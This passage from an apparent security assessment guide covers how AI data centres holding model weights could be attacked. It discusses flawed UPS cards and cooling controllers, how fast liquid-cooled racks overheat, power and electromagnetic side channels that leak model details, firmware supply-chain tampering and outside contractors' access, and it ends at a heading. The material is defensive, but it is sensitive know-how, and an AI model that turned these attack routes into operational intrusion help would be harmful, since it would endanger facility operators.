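A site the company owns can still have something like tenants, because research teams share accelerators and AI agents run code in sandboxes. These sandboxes depend on the same containers, drivers and hypervisors as a public cloud. A flaw such as PwnEscape could let code in one sandbox read whatever else is in the server's memory. The company should run the sandboxes on servers that hold no valuable weights and cannot access the storage where it keeps them.

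## Checking power, cooling and building systems

An attacker could use a data centre's building systems to stop or damage the computers, get into their networks, or help someone walk into the building. An assessor should rate these dangers separately, because a device that poses one may not pose the others.

### The devices, their makers and their networks

The table shows typical arrangements.

| Device | What it does | Some makers | Usual maintainer | Usual network |
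|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery backup (uninterruptible power supply, UPS) | Supplies power until the generators start | Vertiv, Schneider Electric | Maker's engineers | Building network, through an add-on card |
| Power distribution unit (PDU) | Divides power among a rack's servers; some can switch single outlets | Vertiv, Schneider Electric | Site's or tenant's technicians | Management or building network |
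| Coolant distribution unit | Pumps liquid to the racks and passes their heat to the building's water | Vertiv, Schneider Electric | Maker or cooling contractor | Building network, sometimes also the management network |
| Chiller | Cools the building's water | Trane, Carrier | Maker's local office or cooling contractor | Building network, sometimes also a cellular modem |
| Building controllers | Run pumps, fans and valves, and collect alarms | Honeywell, Automated Logic, Trane | Firm that installed them | Building network |
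| Cameras | Record people and vehicles | Pelco, Honeywell | Security contractor | Security network |
| Door readers and their controllers | Check badges and release locks | HID, Johnson Controls | Security contractor | Security network, often linked to the staff directory |

PDUs and coolant units need the closest checking, because both the building's engineers and the server administrators want readings from them. Liquid cooling also divides responsibility. In *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, an article from the colocation company Equinix, Schulz and Ye (2026) explain that the tenant, the equipment makers and the landlord have to agree on temperature, pressure and flow. Each may want its own connection to the coolant unit.

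### Old protocols and slow updates

Many of these devices lack strong authentication because they use old protocols. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a study by the security company TrendAI, dates BACnet to the late 1980s and the oldest industrial protocols to the late 1970s, when designers assumed that everything on the network was trustworthy. Replacing a protocol means upgrading the equipment at both ends, and some small sensors lack the processing power for encryption.

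Claroty's *State of CPS Security* analysed more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centres. It found that 88% of building management systems used insecure protocols and 40% had outdated firmware, as did 59% of power monitoring devices. Claroty sells security products for this kind of equipment, so it benefits from alarming figures, but these are plausible because the protocols are old.

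Updates come late partly because the operator often cannot install them alone. Customers had to contact a regional Trane office for the updated firmware described in CISA's *Trane HVAC Systems Controls*, an earlier advisory on cooling controllers. An update may also restart a controller, so someone has to check that other equipment can carry its load. New flaws keep appearing. Between 9 and 22 March 2026, US advisories covered building products from Trane, Honeywell, Automated Logic and Schneider Electric, according to two weekly lists, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–241)* (2026) and its successor, AV26–265. A site with equipment from all four had to plan four sets of updates in two weeks.

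The Security Industry Association's *SIA Data Center Security Principles* recommend using fewer brands, which makes updates easier to manage. But one flaw then affects more of the site, including the backup equipment. A sensible compromise is to buy from few makers but put the controls for the main and backup equipment on separate network segments.

### How much equipment attackers can reach

Few of these devices are directly on the internet. Claroty counted 993 among 174,577 pieces of data centre infrastructure, or about 0.6%. Another 32,157 (18%) were "one hop" away, meaning they communicated with a system that made risky outgoing connections to the internet. The one-hop share was 41% for PDUs and 33% for cooling equipment.

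One hop is a possible connection on the site's map, and an attacker would still have to take over the system in between. The figures describe ways into the building systems, but they don't show how many of those devices connect onwards to servers that hold model weights.

TrendAI counted 6,300 exposed industrial and building devices within one kilometre of 1,063 US data centres, but the count is less alarming than it sounds. The devices were at 3,991 internet addresses, since one address can answer on several ports. TrendAI took the locations from internet providers' registration records, and 925 devices shared one set of coordinates. It acknowledges that it can't tell whether a device is in a data centre or a nearby office. The same uncertainty affects its finding that newer data centres have more exposed devices around them.

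The search engine company Censys found about 134,000 exposed industrial systems worldwide, roughly 70% of them on consumer or mobile networks. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) notes that the registration data for such a device often names the telephone company instead of the owner. If a contractor leaves a cellular modem on a chiller, a researcher who finds it may have no way to warn the data centre.

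### A flaw in battery network cards

A UPS often connects to the network through a card that the customer buys separately. On 20 May 2025, CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* disclosed two flaws in such cards, each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. One let an attacker bypass the login (CVE-2025-46412), and the other let them run code on the card (CVE-2025-41426). The flaws affected RDU101 firmware up to 1.9.0.0 and IS-UNITY firmware up to 8.4.1.0. Vertiv fixed them in versions 1.9.1.2 and 8.4.3.1, and CISA knew of no attacks. On the same day, CISA (2025) published an advisory on Schneider Electric's Galaxy UPSs.

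Claroty's researchers found the Vertiv flaws and confirmed the login bypass on one second-hand card. *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* explains that an intruder could order the UPS to switch off its output, cutting power to everything it supplies. The researchers write that they could shut off connected devices, but the card they describe ran from a laboratory power supply because they could not afford a UPS. The test therefore proves that an attacker could take over the card. The effect on a whole data centre is an inference, and depends on how many UPSs feed each rack and whether one intruder could reach them all.

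ChannelLife Australia's *Claroty flags data centre risks in Vertiv & Trane kit* (2026) reported the research in June 2026, more than a year after the fix. By then, attackers could use a published explanation of the flaw against any operator that had not updated its cards.

### A flaw in cooling controllers

Trane's Tracer SC+ controls heating and cooling equipment in data centres and other buildings. CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (12 March 2026) lists five flaws in the product family. The most severe, CVE-2026-28252, has a score of 8.1 and let an attacker bypass the login and take full control. Other flaws let an attacker crash the controller or read sensitive information without logging in. CISA again knew of no attacks.

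According to Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat*, the login bypass was in a remote service meant for Trane's own staff, and it worked only if someone had switched that service on. Causing the crash required only access to the controller's web port. The controllers also contained passwords for Trane's remote services that were the same in every device worldwide, so an attacker could extract them from one controller and use them elsewhere. Some controllers provided floor plans without a login, which would help with a physical break-in as much as with a cyberattack.

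Trane released version 6.3 of the SC+ firmware on 1 March 2026, and CISA directs customers to version 6.30.2313 in its advisory. CISA also lists older versions of the original Tracer SC as affected. Trane had planned to end support for that product in December 2022, so an operator that still has one should plan to replace it. TrendAI's scan found 102 exposed Trane devices, but the same doubts about location apply.

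### Seconds to respond when cooling fails

An attacker who stops the cooling in a hall of AI servers leaves the staff very little time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives the power use of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 as 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack, nearly all of which becomes heat. If no heat leaves the coolant, the time until it becomes too hot is:

time = mass of coolant × heat capacity × permitted temperature rise ÷ power

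Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. Designs vary, so suppose that 50 kilograms of coolant circulate through a rack and its nearby pipes, and that the coolant can warm by 20°C before the chips shut down. When the pumps stop, only the coolant already touching the chips absorbs much heat, so the last row is based on an assumed 5 kilograms.

| Case | Power | Coolant absorbing heat | Time to warm by 20°C |
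|---|---|---|---|
| Older rack, pumps running | 10 kW | 50 kg | 7 minutes |
| Vera Rubin rack, pumps running | 200 kW | 50 kg | 21 seconds |
| Vera Rubin rack, pumps stopped | 200 kW | 5 kg | 2 seconds |

The newer rack would need 1,000 kilograms of circulating coolant to restore the seven minutes. The calculation ignores that the metal absorbs heat and that chips slow down when hot, both of which add some time.

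Published estimates of how quickly a liquid-cooling failure takes effect are of the same order. An older experiment, *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, found that a failure could shut a data centre down in less than a minute. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* puts the limit for a single powerful chip at under a second, though Vertiv sells the protection it recommends. A supplier's article, Introl's *Liquid Cooling vs Air* (2025), describes an air-cooled hall of 250 six-kilowatt racks that warmed from 22°C to over 32°C in 75 seconds, though most servers keep running at 32°C.

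The chips normally protect themselves by shutting down. Vertiv warns that memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection. Even if nothing breaks, the training run stops, and 20 seconds may be too short to save a checkpoint.

Accidental failures rarely get that far, because spare pumps usually take over. Bruno Berti of NTT Global Data Centers said in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that the company, which operates nearly 200 megawatts of liquid-cooled capacity, had not had any major failures. Spare pumps protect against independent faults, but an intruder in the controller that runs both the main and spare pumps can stop them all. Data Center Post reports that in some early liquid-cooling designs a single valve, pump or controller can shut down a whole loop.

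An assessor should therefore ask what happens when the building controller fails or sends a bad command. In the safest design, each coolant unit keeps pumping on its own local settings, and separate sensors that the controller can't silence raise the alarm. The assessor should also ask what powers the pumps during a blackout. Vertiv claims that most liquid-cooling installations have no dedicated backup power for the pumps. Without it, the servers could keep running on batteries after the coolant stops flowing.

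### Doors and cameras

Security cameras have the same kinds of flaws as batteries and chillers. *10 Advisories and 3 Updates Published* (Coyle, February 2026) describes a login bypass in Pelco's Sarix Pro 3 cameras, for which Pelco had new firmware. CISA (2026) updated an advisory on Honeywell cameras the same day and again two weeks later. An intruder who controls a camera might be able to stop or replace its picture, but leaving it running can be more useful because it shows when guards pass and who opens which rack.

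The evidence on doors is less direct. TrendAI says that BACnet carries commands for door access and fire systems as well as cooling, so a flawed building controller may be able to affect locks. Fire rules commonly require electrically locked exits to release during an alarm, so someone who can trigger the alarm may be able to open doors without access to the badge system. Guards should watch the released doors until they lock again.

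If a landlord's door system lets a thief into the hall, the damage depends largely on whether the rack has its own lock and whether its disks are encrypted. If the tenant controls a separate lock and camera, the thief would still have to get past them to reach the servers.

### What attackers have done so far

Disruption is the best documented of the dangers, though most known cases were outside AI data centres. Claroty recounts a report from April 2026 that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked the French data centre STOR and the backup-power supplier Alpha Technologies. The attackers took energy and monitoring data and claimed to have access to 120,000 UPSs on 6,000 networks. Claroty mentions no resulting power cut.

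Iranian-affiliated hackers have attacked industrial controllers, including some in US water systems, according to VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed*, which summarises a warning from US agencies. Data centres use the same class of controller to adjust cooling valves and switch to backup power. So the attackers have the relevant skills, but these attacks are not evidence that they have stopped a data centre.

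The public evidence on entry into the computer networks through these systems consists mainly of flaws and warnings. Claroty argues that an intruder could use the passwords in a Trane controller to move deeper into a network, but its researchers demonstrated control of the device and did not go on to reach a server. An attacker could also exploit the camera flaws, but neither advisory describes a break-in that used them.

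### What power use can reveal

Power and cooling equipment can also leak information, because a computer's power use changes with its work. An observer who measures a whole site's power use might learn whether the site is training a model or answering users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops methods for doing this from a meter outside the chips. They are meant for inspectors of AI agreements, but a spy could want the same information. The study used simulated power data, so it does not show how well the methods work at a real site. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides real data for testing such methods. It recorded the power use of Nvidia H100 accelerators every tenth of a second during training, fine-tuning and use, and made the data public.

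Readings from a single accelerator reveal more. In *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is another customer on a shared Nvidia GPU who reads the GPU's power and temperature with an ordinary software tool. The researchers took seven readings a second for two minutes for each model, and trained a classifier on them. On an Nvidia A40, the classifier identified a model's family with more than 89% accuracy on average, and correctly classified details such as the number of layers.

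These details describe the models' architecture, and the readings did not reveal the weights. The models were public, so the researchers could record them in advance. An unreleased model would be harder to recognise. Nvidia responded that operators should switch off such readings for confidential computing and for GPUs divided among tenants. The readings came from the accelerator's own sensor, whereas a rack's PDU normally measures the combined power of whole servers, which gives a much less distinct signal.

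### What electromagnetic emissions can reveal

Chips also give off weak radio signals as they calculate, and researchers have recovered model weights from these signals. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots. The researchers placed a probe near the GPU and recorded about 15 million calculations over ten days. They knew the model's architecture and chose its inputs. For each weight, they predicted the signal that each possible value would produce and kept the value whose prediction matched the recordings best.

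Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended this to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in modern AI accelerators. At close range, they again targeted a small Jetson computer, this time running a two-layer network. They also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090 graphics card, with glass in between, while the card ran a language model with a billion weights. After two million recordings, the correct value of a weight ranked near the top of 5,106 candidates. But they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before that one.

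Without that help, finding one weight could take up to 2^44 guesses (about 18 trillion), and the attacker would have to repeat this for every weight. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the signal from a distance is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it. Companies that fine-tune a public model have more reason to worry, because an attacker may need only the small set of weights they changed.

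An encryption key is much easier to steal than a trillion weights because it is usually no more than 256 bits long, though a thief would still need the encrypted file. IAPS lists keys among the secrets that emissions can expose. It thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended, although outsiders would find this hard to test because the designs are secret. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data centre standards rarely require adequate control of emissions except at classified sites, so an ordinary certificate is little evidence that a site is protected.

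### Building systems as a route to the weights

The argument for treating building systems as a main route to model weights is that many of them are poorly protected and many outsiders maintain them. IAPS adds that a state could tamper with cooling or power equipment before delivery. This equipment stays beside the racks for years, which makes it a good place to hide a receiver. The Foundation for American Innovation also considers building systems more important when the attacker is a state.

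On present evidence, attacks on power, cooling and building systems mainly threaten availability. Stealing a model's weights takes several more steps than stopping the servers, and building equipment is often a poor route for getting the files out. A terabyte would take about 26 years to send over a serial Modbus line at 9,600 bits per second, a common speed for such lines. An intruder could get in through a building controller and send the files out another way, but would then also have to get them past any monitoring on the internet connection.

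A single bad link can make this judgement wrong for a particular site, as the temperature monitor with two network cards did in the made-up example. The assessor should search the map from every building device, including PDUs on the management network and coolant units with several owners. If the search from a device reaches a management server, the device should be listed as a route to theft. If none does, the remaining danger to the weights from building systems comes mostly from the door systems, because someone who gets through the doors can carry out an unencrypted disk without using the network.

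## Tracing where equipment and updates come from

An attacker can tamper with a server or its later firmware updates before they reach a data centre. To judge that risk, an assessor has to know who handled the server, its parts and its firmware, but buyers often know only the company that sold them the server.

### One server's route to the rack

The table follows a typical server with eight accelerators.

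| Stage | Who does the work | What someone there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia or another chip company | Add a hidden circuit, or leave a testing feature switched on |
| Chip manufacture | Foundries such as TSMC; memory makers such as Micron | Alter the circuit, or put a different chip in the package |
| Boards and small parts | Dozens of suppliers, some of them in China | Add a chip, or substitute a fake or cheaper part |
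| Firmware | AMI, the component makers and the server maker | Add malicious code, or make a mistake |
| Assembly and testing | The server maker or its contract manufacturer | Fit different parts or load different firmware |
| Shipping and storage | Freight companies, customs and warehouses | Open the crate, swap a part or reload the firmware |
| Installation | The maker's engineers, a contractor or remote hands | Attach an extra device, or connect a cable to the wrong network |

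An attacker who adds a hidden circuit to a chip's design puts it in every copy, but can't easily choose which data centre gets those copies. Someone in the warehouse can read the delivery address and choose which servers to tamper with. A state interested in one AI company would therefore probably find the later stages of the supply chain easier, because it would need to alter only a few servers and could use ordinary tools.

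A change inside a chip would be much harder to find. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that approves electronic devices for sale, noted in a July order that antivirus software and firewalls are generally not designed to detect malicious circuits, which may stay in a device for its whole life (*Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, 2026).

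*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most situations, but become one when the attacker is in RAND's OC5 class. It also says it is unclear how anyone could be confident that no company in the chip supply chain had introduced a flaw.

### An update's route to the device

A firmware update passes through at least as many hands:

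1. The supplier's programmers change the source code. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, could add to it.
2. They combine it with code from chip makers, open-source projects and other suppliers. An attacker who controls any of that code could reach every product that includes it.
3. A build server turns the source code into a firmware file. An intruder there could alter the file without touching the code that the programmers review.
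4. The supplier signs the file with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can sign their own files.
5. The server maker adapts the file to its own models and signs it again, the stage that held up AMI's fixes for weeks. This adds a second build server and a second key.
6. The data centre's operator downloads the file to its own update server. An intruder there could replace it with an older signed version that has a known flaw.
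7. The device checks the signature and installs the file. A flaw in the check could let in a file that nobody signed.

A digital signature shows only that no one has changed a file since it was last signed. Checking signatures would not have protected customers of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors networks. In 2020, malware on the company's build server swapped in a malicious source file while Orion was being built. The US government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it to up to 18,000 customers. Firmware goes through the same steps as ordinary software like Orion.

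*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public library of Python software in late 2022. It had the same name as a package that test versions of PyTorch, an AI library, needed. The standard installer gave priority to the public library, so it fetched the attacker's copy, and the attacker did not have to break into PyTorch's build system. The package collected user names, settings and files from people's home directories and sent them out. The paper also describes errors in the build system of TensorFlow, another AI library, that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases.

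### Implants, counterfeits and honest flaws

A device that behaves oddly may have a compromised update, a malicious implant, a counterfeit part or an accidental flaw, and each needs a different response. An operator should isolate a device with an implant and keep it for investigators. If a part is counterfeit, the operator should check the rest of its batch. After a compromised update, staff have to replace the firmware and change every password and key the device held. An accidental flaw may need only the maker's fix.

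An implant is hardware or code that someone secretly adds to a device to spy on or sabotage its owner. There is little public evidence of hardware implants in servers. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for brain-related technology, cites two well-known reports. The better-documented one, based on leaked documents, described the NSA intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and installing implants. The other, a 2018 Bloomberg article, alleged that Chinese operatives had used factories in China to add tiny chips to Supermicro's server motherboards, including boards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and Bloomberg did not produce an altered board.

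Counterfeiters usually want money rather than access to the buyer's network. In May 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the Justice Department, suppliers in China had altered old or discarded devices to look like newer models, and some of the equipment reached hospitals and the US military. The counterfeiters had added parts to bypass Cisco's checks for genuine hardware. A buyer of such a device can't rely on those checks to keep out malicious firmware, even if the seller never intended to spy on anyone.

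AMI's login flaw is the clearest case of an unintentional flaw shared by many brands. One supplier's mistake can also spread through an update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* by TIA, a telecommunications trade association. TIA says CrowdStrike had no way to reverse the update and had not released it in phases.

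An operator can install each update on a few servers first, but that leaves the others vulnerable for longer. A week-long trial might be reasonable for a routine update but far too long for one that fixes a flaw attackers are already using.

### The case for moving supply out of China

IAPS argues that Western governments should find out which key data centre components come from China and then move their production to more trusted places. Its reasons are that an attacker could tamper with equipment before delivery and that China could use the dependence as a chokepoint. IAPS considers Chinese-made hardware especially risky but says products made elsewhere may also be susceptible.

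IAPS proposed that the Commerce Department use its powers over foreign communications technology to discourage purchases in the United States. The department had been working on limits on sales of Chinese data-centre equipment. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved them before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi (republished in The Standard as *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*). David Feith, a former Trump official, warned that American data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty".

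The FCC keeps the Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. National security agencies decide what goes on it, and the FCC has to carry out their decisions. Equipment on the list cannot get new FCC approval, which almost every product that emits radio signals needs, even if it emits them unintentionally. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list has grown from particular suppliers to whole categories of foreign-made products.

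| Date | US measure | Effect on an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No new approvals for telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, or for Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment for certain security uses | Keeps new models of their switches and some cameras off the market |
| March 2026 | No approvals for new consumer-grade routers made abroad | Small, since the main routers are a different class |
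| June 2026 | No imports of older, already approved models from companies listed by 2024 | Stops new purchases, but installed equipment may stay |
| July 2026, narrowed in August | No approvals for certain foreign-made power inverters | May affect batteries and solar panels that can feed the grid |
| October 2026 | No approvals for devices with certain parts from listed companies | Reaches inside other brands' equipment |

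An inverter turns direct current, such as a battery's, into alternating current. Under the definition that FCC (2026) published on 20 August, the ban now covers only inverters that can work in parallel with the grid and sometimes supply it. The inverter must also have, or be able to take, a component for remote monitoring or control, and Ethernet counts as a remote connection as well as Wi-Fi. An ordinary UPS that supplies only its own site therefore seems to fall outside the ban, even if its network card has serious flaws.

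### What the component rule leaves out

The October measure matters most for tracing parts. It applies to "logic-bearing" hardware, which Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box* describes as essentially any "smart" component, such as an integrated circuit or module. If Huawei could not get approval for a network switch, no other company can get approval for the same kind of switch with a Huawei chip in it.

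The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC first used the rule in the second half of October, when it barred two products because they contained parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Wiley points out that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban. The FCC publishes a list of some subsidiaries and affiliates, but says it is incomplete.

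The FCC declined to ban parts from every company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, citing a lack of support in the record. A server can therefore still contain a circuit board from an unlisted Chinese company. Whether the rule applies also depends on what the finished device does. A network switch containing a Huawei chip clearly falls under the rule, but a pump controller with the same chip may not, because the entry for Huawei covers telecommunications equipment.

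Cameras are harder to judge. The entries for Hikvision and Dahua cover security surveillance of "critical infrastructure", among other uses. In 2024 a US court rejected the FCC's definition of that term as too broad, and the FCC adopted a new one in July 2026. A data centre owner should take legal advice before assuming its cameras are exempt.

Equipment already in use is another gap. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a Washington research institute that favours tighter restrictions. Its *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) welcomes the June import ban but notes that owners do not have to replace what they already have. In comments to the FCC, FDD (2026) said thousands of approved devices containing listed companies' parts were still installed across the country. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the FCC has asked for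 views on a wider ban and on making suppliers disclose a bill of materials, a list of what a product contains. Those were still proposals when the component rule took effect.

### The objections

Critics first object to the cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group, has asked the FCC for a more targeted approach. Its blog, Project DISCO, cites the group's estimate that restrictions based on place of manufacture could cost American companies and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years. That is small beside AI companies' planned spending, but the estimate doesn't cover IAPS's proposal. Moving the production of servers, transformers and cooling equipment would be a much larger job than the measures so far.

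Supply can also run short. By June 2026, the FCC was letting some makers of consumer routers change parts in approved models because of unavoidable shortages. It also waived until 2029 a rule that would have stopped security updates for foreign-made routers already in use. Approved inverters have a similar waiver. Operators with such equipment need to know when updates might stop, because a ban meant to improve security could then leave known flaws unfixed.

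Supporters of moving production also worry about shortages. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report which warned that China could delay generators, transformers and other parts needed to repair a damaged data centre. The report also described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut a $2 billion site for six months or more, but outsiders can't check this claim because the attack's details are redacted. The warning about spare parts is easier to accept because delaying a shipment requires no secret technique.

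Project DISCO also objects that equipment from a close American ally does not carry the same risk as equipment from an adversary. The bans on whole categories do not distinguish between the two, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says they are widely understood to be aimed at China. Place of manufacture is also a poor guide to some dangers, since SolarWinds and AMI are American companies and the NSA reportedly altered equipment after it left the factory.

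Mapping components is the stronger part of IAPS's proposal. It helps with accidental flaws and counterfeits as well as sabotage, and a company can begin with its next order. Moving production takes years and addresses fewer of these problems. If a company can replace only some of its Chinese-made parts, it should probably start with those that run firmware and connect to the management or storage network. It should also buy spares for equipment that takes many months to replace.

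### What a buyer can check

No single check covers every kind of alteration.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | No one changed the file after the supplier signed it | Code added before signing, a stolen key, or an old version with a known flaw |
| Reference measurements | The installed firmware matches the supplier's fingerprint | A supplier's copy that is itself malicious, and parts that can't report a fingerprint reliably |
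| Inspection on arrival | Broken seals, wrong labels, and parts that differ from photographs or X-rays of a good server | Changes inside a chip, and fakes that look identical |
| Sample teardown | A fault or substitution common to a whole batch | A few altered servers among thousands |
| Second supplier | Odd behaviour in one maker's equipment but not the other's | Parts and firmware that both makers buy from the same company |

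Attestation compares the fingerprint of a device's firmware with a reference fingerprint published by the supplier. If an attacker has altered the supplier's build server, the supplier will publish the fingerprint of the malicious version, and every device running that version will match it. With open-source firmware such as OpenBMC, an operator can compile the code and compare the result with the supplier's version, provided the build process produces an identical file each time. Operators cannot check chip makers' closed code this way.

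A teardown means taking a server apart and examining its boards and chips, which usually makes it unfit for use. For a small sample, the chance of picking at least one altered server is roughly:

chance = 1 − (1 − altered servers ÷ all servers)^(servers opened)

Suppose a site has 12,500 servers and its staff open 50.

| Altered servers | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
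| 125 | 40% |
| 1,250 | More than 99% |

Staff would need to open about 3,200 servers to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the ten altered ones, and they would still have to recognise the alteration. Teardowns are therefore worthwhile for finding counterfeit batches but unlikely to catch a state that alters a handful of machines. Choosing the sample at random after delivery at least stops a supplier from sending its best servers for inspection.

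A second supplier is most useful for availability, but for accelerators there may be no practical alternative, because there are few makers and much of a company's software may run on only one type of chip. The Foundation for American Innovation says this scarcity gives buyers little power to demand better security. Hardware security academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said chip and device makers rarely ask leading research laboratories to try to break their products. Hardware security modules are devices built to protect secret keys, including the keys that sign firmware, and one expert said researchers had broken every one they had got hold of. Although this is one person's account, it is a reason to ask suppliers who has tested their modules.

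For the most sensitive sites, Thiergart and colleagues would combine counterfeit detection, physical inspection, tamper detection and screening of developers. They would also extend these requirements to the suppliers' own suppliers. A certificate can show that such a process exists. TIA's SCS 9001 standard, for example, covers whether a company can trace its components. But a certificate does not prove that a particular server has not been compromised, so the buyer still has to check what arrives.

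### Replacement parts and returned drives

Checks made when equipment is delivered go out of date quickly, because a large site needs replacement parts every day. These parts are often shipped in a hurry, and some may be refurbished returns from other customers. A server sent away for repair passes through a shipper and a workshop again.

A used replacement drive can easily pass for a new one. In early 2025, the German technology publisher Heise reported that buyers had received used Seagate data centre drives sold as new. Someone had reset the usual record of hours in use, so an operator that checked only that record would have accepted the drives. A second log on the drives still held the real figure.

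Replacement parts therefore need the same checks as the original equipment. Staff can do most of these in advance on parts in the site's own store, so that the checks don't delay restarting a failed training run. They should load an approved firmware version and compare its fingerprint with those of identical parts already in use. If an urgent part must be installed unchecked, staff should keep valuable weights off that server until someone has checked the part.

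Parts that leave the site can carry data out with them. Makers often expect customers to return a failed drive to get a warranty replacement. Staff may be unable to erase the drive because it no longer accepts commands, even though the chips or disks inside still hold the data. A 30-terabyte drive could hold 30 copies of a one-terabyte model. If the operator encrypted the drive from the start and kept the key elsewhere, it can destroy every copy of the key and return the drive. Otherwise it should keep the drive and have it shredded. Some server makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives, and the extra cost is easy to justify for a drive that has held model weights.

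Someone also has to check that the contractor did the work. In 2022, Morgan Stanley's wealth management business agreed to pay $35 million after the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the business had hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, even though the movers had no experience of destroying data. Some of the devices appeared on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. An AI company can guard against this by recording each drive's serial number when it leaves the rack and checking it off when a witness sees the drive destroyed, rather than accepting one certificate for a lorryload.

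## Listing the outside people and organisations with access

Morgan Stanley's movers had the bank's permission to take the drives away. Dozens of firms have some form of authorised access to a large AI data centre. Their staff carry badges, log in remotely, bring spare parts or receive diagnostic files. An attacker who recruits or impersonates one of them gets the same access, so a map of the attack surface needs to include these people as well as the machines.

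### Who they are and who can remove them

The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary. A managed service firm runs part of a customer's IT, such as its network or help desk, under contract.

| Group | Usual access | Who vets them | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' field engineers | Visitor's badge, a laptop plugged into the equipment, spare parts | Their employer | Site's operator cancels the badge; the equipment's owner removes any login |
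| Remote hands | Permanent badge, keys to tenants' racks, requests from a support portal | Building's operator | Building's operator; a tenant can only change its own locks or stop sending requests |
| Installers | Temporary badges for whole crews, the equipment's first passwords | Their employer, often a subcontractor | Main contractor or site's operator; the owner has to change the passwords |
| Cooling and power contractors | Badge, standing login to controllers, sometimes a cellular modem | Their employer | Landlord or owner; someone may have to unplug the modem |
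| Guards and cleaners | Permanent badge, often for night shifts; guards may also issue badges | Their employer; many places also license guards | Site's operator, once the employer reports a departure |
| Cloud support desks | Support portal, diagnostic files, sometimes temporary access to a customer's machines | Cloud operator | Cloud operator; the customer can withdraw permissions it granted |
| Managed service firms | Standing administrator logins to many systems | The firm itself | AI company, if it knows about every account |
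| Business-software suppliers | Digital keys that let their software read messages, calendars or staff records | The supplier; customers usually review the company and not its people | AI company's IT department, by cancelling the keys |

Sending a diagnostic file can grant access, though people rarely think of it that way. When a device fails, its maker's support desk may ask for logs, settings or a copy of its memory, and any of these can contain passwords. A copy of the memory of a server running a model could also contain part of the model. In autumn 2023, an intruder entered the customer-support system of Okta, whose software handles logins for other companies, and opened files that customers had uploaded. Okta counted 134 affected customers. Some of the files held session tokens, which a browser presents to show that its user has already logged in. The intruder used them to take over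 sessions at five customers without a password.

An operator can cancel a badge in seconds, but only after someone reports that the holder has left. Suppose 40 outside firms each have 25 people with a badge or a login, and a fifth of those people change jobs every year. If their employers take 30 days to report each of the 200 departures, about 16 former workers would still have access on any given day. If access expired every seven days unless the employer renewed it, that number would fall to about two.

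Some firms use one login for all their engineers. The operator then can't remove one engineer's access without changing the password for the others, and its logs don't show which engineer did what.

No single record lists every outside person and organisation with access. The badge system covers people who enter the building, and the login system covers named accounts, but a supplier that only receives files appears in neither. The assessor can start with the accounts department, because almost every outside firm sends invoices. Subcontractors invoice the contractor that hired them, so the assessor has to ask each contractor for the names of its subcontractors. The IT department can also export a list of the outside programs that have permission to read the company's messages.

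Each permission then becomes an arrow on the map. Arrows run from a remote-hands technician to every rack they can open. Another arrow runs from the support portal to the technician, because the technician acts on requests typed into the portal.

### Stolen support logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

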